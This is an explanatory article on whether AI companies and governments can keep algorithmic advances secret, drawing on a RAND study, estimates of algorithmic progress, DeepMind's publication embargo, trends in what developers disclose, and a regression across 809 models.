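# Can AI algorithmic advances be kept from spreading? Publication, trade secrets and scaffolds around language models

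## What an algorithmic advance is and how it spreads

An algorithmic advance in artificial intelligence (AI) is a method that gets more capability from the same computing power or gives an existing model a new capability. Debate about such methods centres on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies turn these models into chatbots, coding assistants and other products. A developer that learns of another's method gets much of the benefit without paying for the research. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their best methods secret, and governments that see AI as a matter of national security have their own. Whether either can succeed depends on what a method consists of and how it spreads.

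AI progress depends on computing power, or "compute" (chips and the arithmetic they perform), data (the text, images and recordings a model learns from) and algorithms (the methods chips use to turn that data into a working model). Algorithms are harder to control than chips, which customs officers can count, or datasets, which a company can keep private.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives a working definition of an "algorithmic insight" as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it cheaper, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition excludes compute, raw data, the finished model and anything already in every textbook. The study sorts algorithmic insights into three groups.

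Training insights change how developers build a model. In 2022, for example, DeepMind found that, for a given amount of computing power, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Post-training insights improve a model after its main training phase. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Inference and deployment insights are about how to run a finished model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model only checks them, so answers arrive sooner.

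Scaffolds belong to the inference and deployment group. A scaffold is the software around a language model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and loops until a task is done. The groups overlap, since an appendix to the same RAND study lists scaffolding frameworks under post-training. A scaffold does not change the model, so almost anyone who can send text to a model can write one.

### Effective compute

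Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs a year later to reach the same performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, a developer with an unchanged budget has twice the effective compute.

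Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods yield a roughly threefold gain each year, while training compute for the most advanced models grows roughly fivefold. Multiplying these estimates gives about fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, though the researchers say only that it grows more than tenfold.

The threefold figure has a narrow base. It goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who gathered test results for more than 200 language models from the years 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its size N and the amount of training text D:

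L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages each year, and looked for the percentages that best fitted the record. They estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction each year. The estimate covers only the main training phase, so it leaves out later fine-tuning, prompting techniques and search, which make up most of two of RAND's three groups.

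Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on one common scale and puts the rate at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50, or about ninefold (3 to 40) when tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models. The ranges are wide because the calculation depends on how much capability improves with extra compute when the methods stay the same, and only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data to estimate this. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold.

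At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability. This comes close to measuring how fast latecomers can follow. The sixtyfold figure depends on weights that its author assigned by judgement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at threefold, but for the cost of running models rather than training them, so its agreement with the older figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

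Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, has since reviewed the whole literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The published estimates he found, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, including post-training, is tenfold, and he would give 80 percent odds to a figure between 2 and 50. At tenfold rather than threefold, effective compute would grow fiftyfold a year. The evidence supports little more precision than "several times a year".

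Ho also doubts that the figures reflect a steady series of clever ideas, and suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data. RAND's definition covers this gain only in part, because the know-how for cleaning and curating data counts as an insight but the dataset itself does not.

Another doubt, which matters more for the spread of methods, comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much extra compute each then needed. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The trend in the 2024 paper implies a factor of about 22,000 over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from two changes whose benefit grows with the compute a developer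 has. These are the 2022 finding on training budgets and, much larger, the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text strictly in sequence, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Together, the two changes make up 88 percent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

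Ho finds this plausible but not conclusive, because the experiments stop at about 10^18 operations and the conclusion is about models trained with 10^23. If the conclusion holds, a leaked method of this kind helps a company with a large data centre a great deal but a university group rather little.

### An insight compared with a file of weights

The obvious thing to steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They fill a large file. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A company can keep the file on a few guarded servers and monitor their outgoing connections. Under RAND's earlier guidance on weights, no copy should be kept on a laptop. A thief who gets past these protections and has the chips to run the model has a working product at once.

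An insight may fit in a sentence. It can be found in code, design documents, chat messages and slides, and everyone who worked on it carries it in their head. Participants in the workshop behind the RAND study thought that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Methods and weights also differ in what they give the recipient. Weights are a single product, while a method can be used in successive generations of models. If a rival had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it, the rival would have had no model to deploy but could have improved every model it trained from then on, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. A method is useful in this way only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief who lacks these can still sell it to someone who has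 them. Scaffolds are the exception, because using one requires only access to a model and some programming skill.

Anyone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods used to make it, so a company that wants to keep those methods secret has to protect the weights too.

### What makes a method easy or hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge an insight by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it spreads, while transferability and shelf life affect how much it is worth to whoever gets it. Shelf life covers both how long the method stays useful before something better replaces it and how long it takes somebody else to find the same method.

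Two cases show how much insights can differ. The first is attention, the central idea of the transformer. For each word, the model calculates how much every other word in view matters to it, and it does this for all the words in parallel. Attention's inventors published it in 2017, so treating it as a secret is a thought experiment. The second is a company's complete training pipeline, the code and settings that turn raw text into a finished model on thousands of chips. The entries below apply RAND's properties to each case, and several are judgements rather than measurements.

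| Property | Attention | A full training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how much there is to carry away | One idea, which an expert can explain over coffee | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access: who needs it for their work | Anyone who writes or repairs the model's code | Many engineers, but most need only a part |
| Medium: where it lives | Heads, notes, code, the layout of the weights file | Code repositories, settings, manuals, the habits of a team |
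| Observability: what outsiders can infer | Something, from a model's speed, outputs and test scores | Very little |
| Transferability: where else it works | Text, images and much else | Parts of it fit only one company's chips and tools |
| Shelf life: how long it gives an advantage | Long, unless others find it: the transformer still dominates | Short for many parts, which engineers keep replacing |

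Attention is hard to protect by nearly every measure that matters to a security officer, and it was very valuable. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer improved performance as much as a sevenfold increase in compute would have (with an interval from about 3 to 46), which equals nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. The pipeline is easier to protect because it is so large. An employee cannot memorise it and has to copy files, which leaves traces, and the files may be of limited use without the people who know why each setting was chosen. A company can also split a pipeline among teams so that nobody holds all of it, though it is hard to see how anyone would split a single idea such as attention. Splitting work this way, called compartmentalization, is a major part of RAND's five security levels for algorithmic insights.

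Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot assume that its most important secrets are the bulky ones.

### Six routes out

A developer may publish a method in a paper, a technical report or open code. Staff who change employers take what they know with them, whether or not they take any files. Outsiders can study how a product behaves and work out the method behind it. For example, any user can see that reasoning models work through a problem before answering. A rival can also train its own model on the product's outputs (distillation), which reproduces some of what the method achieved without revealing the method. Code and documents can leak by accident, or someone can steal them. In independent discovery, a second group arrives at the same method without access to the first group's information.

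Different measures work against different routes. A company can simply stop publishing. It can hide some of what its model produces, but as long as it has customers, it can't fully prevent others from studying its product or training on the outputs. Locks, vetting and monitoring work against theft, but less well against what employees remember. The security experts RAND consulted judged that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could feasibly exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Secrecy can't stop others from discovering an advance independently, though it can deny them hints.

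### Four aims of a restriction

People have different reasons for keeping methods from spreading, and a restriction that serves one purpose may be useless for another. A company that wants a commercial lead needs to keep a method from its rivals for as long as the method earns money, which may be only months. It can tolerate a hobbyist learning the method, provided the hobbyist tells nobody.

A government that wants a national lead in AI tries to keep algorithmic advances from leaving the country. Their spread among its own companies does it no harm and may help, but a single transfer to a capable laboratory in a rival state can undo the whole effort.

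If the aim is to reduce misuse, the concern is cheap methods that small groups and individuals can use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pick out fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding because these could let a few people get much more out of a model that anyone can download. A technique that helps only in a giant data centre hardly matters here, at least until computing becomes much cheaper. The researchers take no position on whether the wide spread of general improvements does more good than harm, a question they describe as highly contested.

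Slowing progress is the hardest aim to achieve. Secrecy helps a little, since developers who cannot build on one another's results have to repeat work. But even if a company keeps a method completely secret, it can still use that method to improve its next model.

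## From the transformer paper to publication limits at Google DeepMind

A method can leave a company in several ways, but the company fully controls only publication. For most of the 2010s the leading AI companies published freely, including work that strengthened their rivals, such as Google's 2017 transformer paper. By 2025 Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was reportedly holding some papers back for six months and others permanently.

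### How research gets out, and why companies let it

Most AI research first appears on arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free online repository that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. Authors upload a paper before any journal or conference has reviewed it. Moderators check that it fits the subject and looks like scholarly work, but they don't referee it, so its results may be wrong. A paper that raises no questions usually goes online within a few days, and anyone can then read it. Authors can withdraw a paper, but its earlier versions stay on the site.

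Peer review comes after posting on arXiv, mostly at large annual conferences, and takes months. Google's researchers posted the transformer paper in June 2017 and presented it at a conference in December. A six-month embargo therefore delays a paper by roughly the time that posting on arXiv saves.

Companies had good reasons to publish their research. It helped them recruit, because researchers with doctorates build their careers on papers, and many accept less money for the right to publish. The economist Scott Stern showed this for biologists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers each had received. Papers also bring a reputation. DeepMind contributed to 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted, a news site about European start-ups.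 Outsiders also test published methods, find their faults and improve them, and the company can use the improvements.

A patent application has to describe the invention, so a company that files one gives up secrecy. Publishing a method also makes it hard for anyone else to patent. Google filed for a patent on the transformer shortly before posting the paper and received it in the United States in 2019. There is no public sign that Google has used the patent against a rival.

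### The paper Google gave away

Eight Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, and Google released code for it. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design and presented it in June 2018, four months before Google's researchers posted BERT, their best-known transformer model of the period. Google put BERT into its search engine in 2019. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, another transformer, in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" and reorganised to catch up, as Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

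The dates only partly support the conclusion that Google armed its competitors by publishing the transformer paper. More than five years passed between the paper and ChatGPT, and for most of that time Google had the design, several of its inventors and more computing power than almost anyone else. A six-month delay in 2017 might have held up the first GPT model, but it could hardly have determined who launched a popular chatbot in 2022. Google would have had to keep the design secret for years to do that, while others were already working on similar ideas. Researchers in Montreal had used an earlier form of attention for translation in 2014.

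### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) now had to wait six months if managers considered them "strategic". *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several people's approval before publishing.

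Some papers were never published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. According to Márquez, one current researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today.

DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shares a lot of research, hundreds of papers a year according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a blogger's summary of the newspaper's report. It also argued that the new process helps researchers because they learn early whether they can publish a project and so waste less effort.

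All these accounts go back to one newspaper article with unnamed sources, so repetition by other outlets adds no evidence. The strongest evidence is DeepMind's own acknowledgement. Outsiders don't know how many papers the embargo has delayed. A count of hundreds of published papers doesn't show much either, because the policy affects which papers appear. Google researchers did publish new model designs after the article, including Nested Learning, a November 2025 proposal for models that keep learning after their main training. But nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini uses it.

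In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). In August he became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over running it day to day. A Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google does not appear to have announced whether the embargo still stands.

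### What other companies disclose

In March 2023, two years before the report on DeepMind, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a long technical report that left out the model's size and detailed design, the hardware, the training compute, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models, and promised to show more to selected outsiders who could advise on how much to disclose. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the stronger reason at the time and that safety would become more important.

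The report did reveal that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final training error from much smaller models, some trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute or less. A rival could learn from this that such predictions were possible, which is useful to know before spending a large sum on a training run, but could not learn how to make GPT-4.

The change is clearest in comparison with OpenAI's own 2020 paper on GPT-3 and the report on DeepSeek-V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with weights anyone can download.

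| What the developer disclosed | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion weights | Withheld | 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for each word or word fragment |
| Design | Number and width of layers | "Transformer-style" | Full description with equations |
| Training text | Sources and their proportions | Public and licensed data, no details | Amount (14.8 trillion words or word fragments), sources only in general terms |
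| Training compute | About 3 × 10^23 operations | Withheld | About 2.8 million chip-hours |

Most large releases now come with a system card, a document mainly about a model's risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, names broad sources of training data and explains that the reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning to think before they answer. Nearly all the rest concerns safety tests. The card also describes one training method, "safe completions", which teaches a model to give as much harmless help as it can with a risky question instead of simply refusing. OpenAI published a separate paper on this method. Anthropic's cards from 2025 also cover training in a few general paragraphs and consist mostly of test results.

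Several Chinese developers still explain their methods in enough detail for a competent team to try them. The DeepSeek-V3 report shows how to reduce the memory a model needs for earlier text and how to train with less precise arithmetic that takes less computing power. DeepSeek later also published the training method for its reasoning model R1. Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a change to the training procedure that prevented the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a long training run. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet *36Kr* in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage against a disruptive technology and that openness attracts talent, which is much the same reason American companies once had for publishing.

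These companies are not open about everything. Their reports contain little about how they collect and clean data, which may be where much of the progress lies. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by researchers at four American universities, DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored in the bottom half of 13 companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), in which the researchers present the results, warns against treating downloadable weights as a sign of general openness. (HAI is Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.)

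The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta, which had released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, fell from 60 to 31. Part of the drop in the average comes from new criteria and from four newly added companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The index also covers energy use, risk and effects on society, so a company can describe its algorithms well and still get a poor score.

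Counts of released training code come closer to measuring the spread of methods. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only 4 with code under an open-source licence, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2020 the two groups were about equal. The exact ratio may have changed since the report was published, because the web version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, counts 59 American models, while the report counts 50.

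The second count, in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), covers papers at five large AI conferences. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. The remaining company papers document their data and code better than earlier ones did. The researchers suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, which would explain both changes. The falling share is consistent with companies publishing less but doesn't prove it, because growth in academic papers would also lower industry's share.

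### What a six-month embargo is worth

A rough calculation shows how much a company could gain. Suppose methods improve by a factor g each year and the company keeps all the improvements of the last m months to itself. Its advantage in effective compute is then

g^(m/12)

At the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues' estimate supports, a six-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 3. It is worth about 2.4 at sixfold, the central figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and about 3.2 at Ho's own guess of tenfold. The advantage doesn't build up, because each month the company finds something new and publishes an older paper, so its rivals stay six months behind.

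A factor of 1.7 is useful but not decisive, because with training compute growing fivefold a year, a rival would make up the difference in roughly four months.

The real gain must be much smaller, because no company finds all the improvements itself. If DeepMind produced a fifth of the field's progress (an illustrative figure) and withheld all of it, the factor would drop from 1.7 to about 1.12, and at the sixfold rate from 2.4 to about 1.2. The embargo also covers only "strategic" papers. Some of their content reaches rivals anyway through departing staff or independent discovery, and some sources of progress, such as careful work on data, would never have gone into a paper.

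Secrecy can be more valuable than this suggests, for two reasons. First, progress is uneven, and a half-year that produced something like the transformer would be worth far more than an average one. Second, the calculation doesn't cover papers that a company blocks permanently. The value of blocking them depends on how long others take to find the same thing.

### The dispute over openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shaped much of the debate with *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about capabilities (code, scientific results, data) from openness about safety techniques and about an organisation's goals. He expected openness about capabilities to do mostly good in the near term, because more people could use a useful technology sooner.

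Bostrom worried about the longer term, when some group is close to building a very powerful AI system. A developer far ahead of the rest can stop for a few months to make its system safer without losing first place. Openness shortens that lead. When rivals are close behind, any precaution that slows a developer down or weakens its system may let a rival overtake it, so the developers most willing to skip precautions gain an advantage. Bostrom weighed this against the danger that secrecy leaves the benefits and the power with a small group. He was much more favourable to openness about safety techniques, because every developer should want its rivals to use them.

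The argument holds only if the leader uses its extra months to improve safety rather than to sell more products. Publishing less also slows progress, a drawback that looks like a benefit in Bostrom's race. Hassabis told Albergotti that the retreat from open research was one of the limits on the pace of AI, and that a slower pace might be good. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, objects mainly to this slowdown. She told The Next Web that researchers in many fields would lose access to DeepMind's work, and she doubted that the company would still release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily.

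In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask the narrower question of whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. They start from computer security, where researchers commonly publish a software flaw once the vendor has had time to fix it. This works because attackers might well find the flaw themselves, and because the vendor can often fix it for every user with one update.

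Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the same conditions hold for a given piece of AI research: whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can understand and apply it, and whether a defence exists and can reach everyone who needs it. The answers often favour disclosure less for AI than for software. For example, no patch can stop people from believing a convincing fake voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI scientists against simply adopting the security community's preference for disclosure. But their questions don't yield a general rule, because a paper on detecting fake voices and one on making them could get opposite answers.

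Another complaint is that secrecy hides safety findings as well as commercial ones. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, among other work. DeepMind answered, in Berkowitz's summary, that it follows responsible disclosure, which gives a company time to repair a flaw before the public hears of it. That justifies a delay but not suppressing the finding after the repair, and it doesn't apply to a paper that merely shows Gemini doing worse than a competitor.

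Contracts can have the same effect as publication rules. In autumn 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain protested against a clause that bans them from ever criticising Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. They feared it could stop them from warning the public about AI risks. Google removed the post-employment part from new contracts and told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, but it did not change existing contracts. British law already overrides such clauses where they would block protected whistleblowing.

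A lab that wants to publish its safety work and withhold the rest will find the two hard to separate. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly from researchers who wanted AI systems to follow human wishes, but it also helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT.

All these arguments depend on whom withholding delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of the question for the release of model weights, and much of the reasoning carries over to methods. Each group denied access finds a substitute sooner or later, by developing one, stealing one or waiting for somebody else's release. If the group does so at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it has a substitute after t years is

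1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's starting rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for the many separate groups who work on defence. After six months, about 38 percent of the adversaries would have a substitute, but only about 30 percent of the defenders. Whenever the adversaries' rate is higher, restriction gives them more time with the capability than the defenders get. Both rates are assumptions, and even if they were right, release would not necessarily be better, because restriction most hinders casual attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability. Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, comes out best under some choice of values.

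Other large AI companies are the outsiders most able to learn a training method under embargo, because they can hire people who know it. Employees of leading laboratories told Albergotti that staff change companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors and by then a co-leader of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, Nolan reports. An embargo can itself lead researchers to leave. One researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some left DeepMind for that reason. Universities and small companies can rarely hire such people and have to wait for the paper. They lack the computing power to train a leading model with the method, but the delay keeps them from studying, checking and building on it. The delay may hardly affect Google's main competitors.

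## How much of model performance is owed to secrets: an estimate from 809 models

Embargoes, leaks and well-informed new employees matter only to the extent that a company's private methods make its models better. Outsiders can't inspect those methods, but they can compare results. If two companies train models with equal computing power in the same months and one model scores higher, something besides compute and common knowledge caused the difference. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, apply this idea to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measure performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects.

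### The equation

The three researchers, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fitted one equation to all the models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of a model's score y, corrected for lucky guesses. Log-odds are 0 at a score of 50 percent, about 1 at 73 percent and about 2 at 88 percent. Using log-odds keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100 percent and accounts for points being harder to gain near the top.

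On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is the training compute, counted as six operations per weight per token (a word or word fragment) of training text. β is the rise in log-odds when compute grows tenfold. δ depends on the release date and stands for progress that all developers share. The researchers divide the data into three periods and set δ to zero for the first, which ends in September 2023. ν depends on the developer and is the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten companies each have their own ν. The other developers are divided into three groups by the average size of their training runs, and each group shares a ν, which is set to zero for the small developers. ε is the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from its compute, release date and developer.

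Each of these effects can be converted into compute. Since tenfold compute adds β to the log-odds, an effect of δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(δ/β)

The estimates are 0.789 for β and 0.692 for δ in the last period, July 2024 to March 2025. This gives an M of 7.5, meaning that a developer in the first period needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to reach the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of between three and four per year. This is close to the rate Ho and colleagues found in older data.

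### What the 809 models show

All ten companies get more out of their compute than the small developers do. DeepSeek's advantage is 2.3-fold and Microsoft's is 60.5-fold, with Nvidia's slightly higher. Models from the same developer also differ widely. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

Performance depends on the logarithm of these factors, so their effect on scores is smaller than their size suggests. The scores below show what each factor would do for a model that starts at 50 percent.

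| Advantage | Added log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (DeepSeek over small developers) | 0.29 | 57% |
| 7.5-fold (shared progress) | 0.69 | 67% |
| 10-fold (more compute) | 0.79 | 69% |
| 41-fold (strong over weak models of one developer) | 1.27 | 78% |
| 60.5-fold (Microsoft over small developers) | 1.41 | 80% |
| 5,000-fold (growth in the top model's compute) | 2.92 | 95% |

Mertens and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in scores each term explains. Compute accounts for 32 percent across all 809 models and 45 percent among the 122 models from the ten companies. They repeat the calculation for the larger and smaller halves of those 122. Depending on the sample, developer effects account for 14 to 34 percent and shared progress for 3 to 10 percent. Differences between individual models account for the rest, which is 47 percent in the full sample, 36 percent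 among the ten companies, 39 percent among their larger models and 32 percent among their smaller ones.

The best models depend on compute most of all. The top score rose from about 30 percent in the first period, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to about 85 percent in the last, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. Lower efficiency subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's.

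The share of the top model's performance attributed to compute rose from 77 to 88 percent. This share depends on the amount of compute chosen as the baseline, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures with a baseline near 10^18 operations, and a higher baseline would give compute a smaller share.

Methods matter more for small models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 17 percent using about 10^23.1 operations, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18 percent using a fiftieth as many. Shared progress and Nvidia's developer effect contributed about equally to this reduction. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company's private methods mostly help it build models of a given quality with less compute and do little to raise the top score.

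### What else hides in the developer effect

The term ν covers everything that makes one company's models persistently better for their compute, whether it is secret or not. The two largest effects, Microsoft's and Nvidia's, partly reflect published methods. Microsoft's open models from these years were mostly the small Phi series, which it trained heavily on textbook-like material written by larger models. It described this approach publicly in 2023. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs, and it published that method too. Minitron's compute figure matches the retraining alone, and the original model took roughly 300 times as much. In both cases, a good part of the apparent advantage comes from compute already used for another model.

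A company with a better text collection could also show a large developer effect without any unusual algorithm. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which Patel and Han took the leading public training recipe and the leading public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on many combinations of the two. Over the whole period, better text cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The experiment stopped at 10^19 operations, and Patel and Han think that large models may gain less from careful text selection because they have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

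The equation can also undercount secrets. If several companies learn the same unpublished method during these years, part of the gain counts as shared progress although the public never saw the method. If one company makes a discovery midway, much of the gain ends up in ε because ν is fixed over time. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they have too few models per company to let ν change over time. The 41-fold spread within companies may thus include secrets alongside failed experiments and models built for purposes other than passing exams.

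The 809 models are also not independent of one another. Most come from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where the researchers traced 770 entries to 211 base models. Many entries are existing models that somebody trained a little further, and these variants normally get the compute figure of their base model. This probably explains some of the large share attributed to individual models.

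The estimates are very weak for the companies most likely to have valuable secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish the compute behind their leading models, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. The effects for these three companies and for DeepSeek are not statistically distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's effect corresponds to about ten times the small developers' efficiency, but the standard error is large enough to be consistent with anything from a fifth of their efficiency to more than 500 times it (holding β fixed).

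The training compute assumed for GPT-4.5 alone affects the result. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10^27 operations, while Epoch AI lists a speculative 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, which came out several months later. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the assumed amount, compute's contribution to the rise in the top score would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1.

The researchers repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the top model of the last period. Compute is still the largest contributor, at 1.5, about twice as much as shared progress. However, the contributions printed for this comparison add up to 1.2, while the printed total is 2.5, so the exact values are unreliable. The researchers also tried other curves in place of the log-odds and shorter time periods, and got similar results.

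The shared gain is less stable than those checks suggest. Applying the same conversion to the separate regressions gives 2.2-fold for the ten companies together, 1.7-fold for the smaller half of their models and about 51-fold for the larger half. Only the 51-fold estimate is based on an effect clearly different from zero. The estimates differ mainly because tenfold compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds among the smaller models but only 0.47 among the larger ones, so the same improvement in score corresponds to far more compute for the larger models.

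The study is good evidence that a company can't stay in front on clever methods alone, but much weaker evidence of what a company loses when a competitor with a similar data centre learns those methods. The top model's compute grew 5,000-fold between the two dates compared, far more than the difference between two leading companies at the same date. If a rival has half the leader's compute and lacks methods worth a factor of ten in compute, the methods account for most of the difference between them, even if nearly all of the progress since 2022 came from larger training runs.

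Finally, the data are old, ending in March 2025. The researchers also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they couldn't measure the compute these models use while answering. When the ten are included, top scores depend less on training compute, though it remains the largest factor. Patel and Han note that much of the last two years' progress came from reinforcement learning, which companies apply after the main training phase. MMLU-Pro also leaves little room for higher scores, since GPT-4.5 already scored 85 percent, and it doesn't test whether a model can carry out long tasks.

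### Two advances that everybody could read about

The sources of past gains also give evidence about the value of secrets. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they could reconstruct to two changes, the transformer and DeepMind's finding on training budgets, both of which were public.

An LSTM keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size, so early material fades, while a transformer can look back at any earlier word directly. Gundlach and colleagues measured how far each design's error lies above a floor that no model can get below. For an LSTM this remaining error falls with compute C roughly as a·C^(−p), and for a transformer as b·C^(−q), where q is larger than p. To match a transformer, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor of

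k·C^(q/p − 1)

where k is a constant. The exponent is positive, so the factor grows with C. They put it at about 77 for the training runs of 2017 and 352 for those of 2023. These are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million weights.

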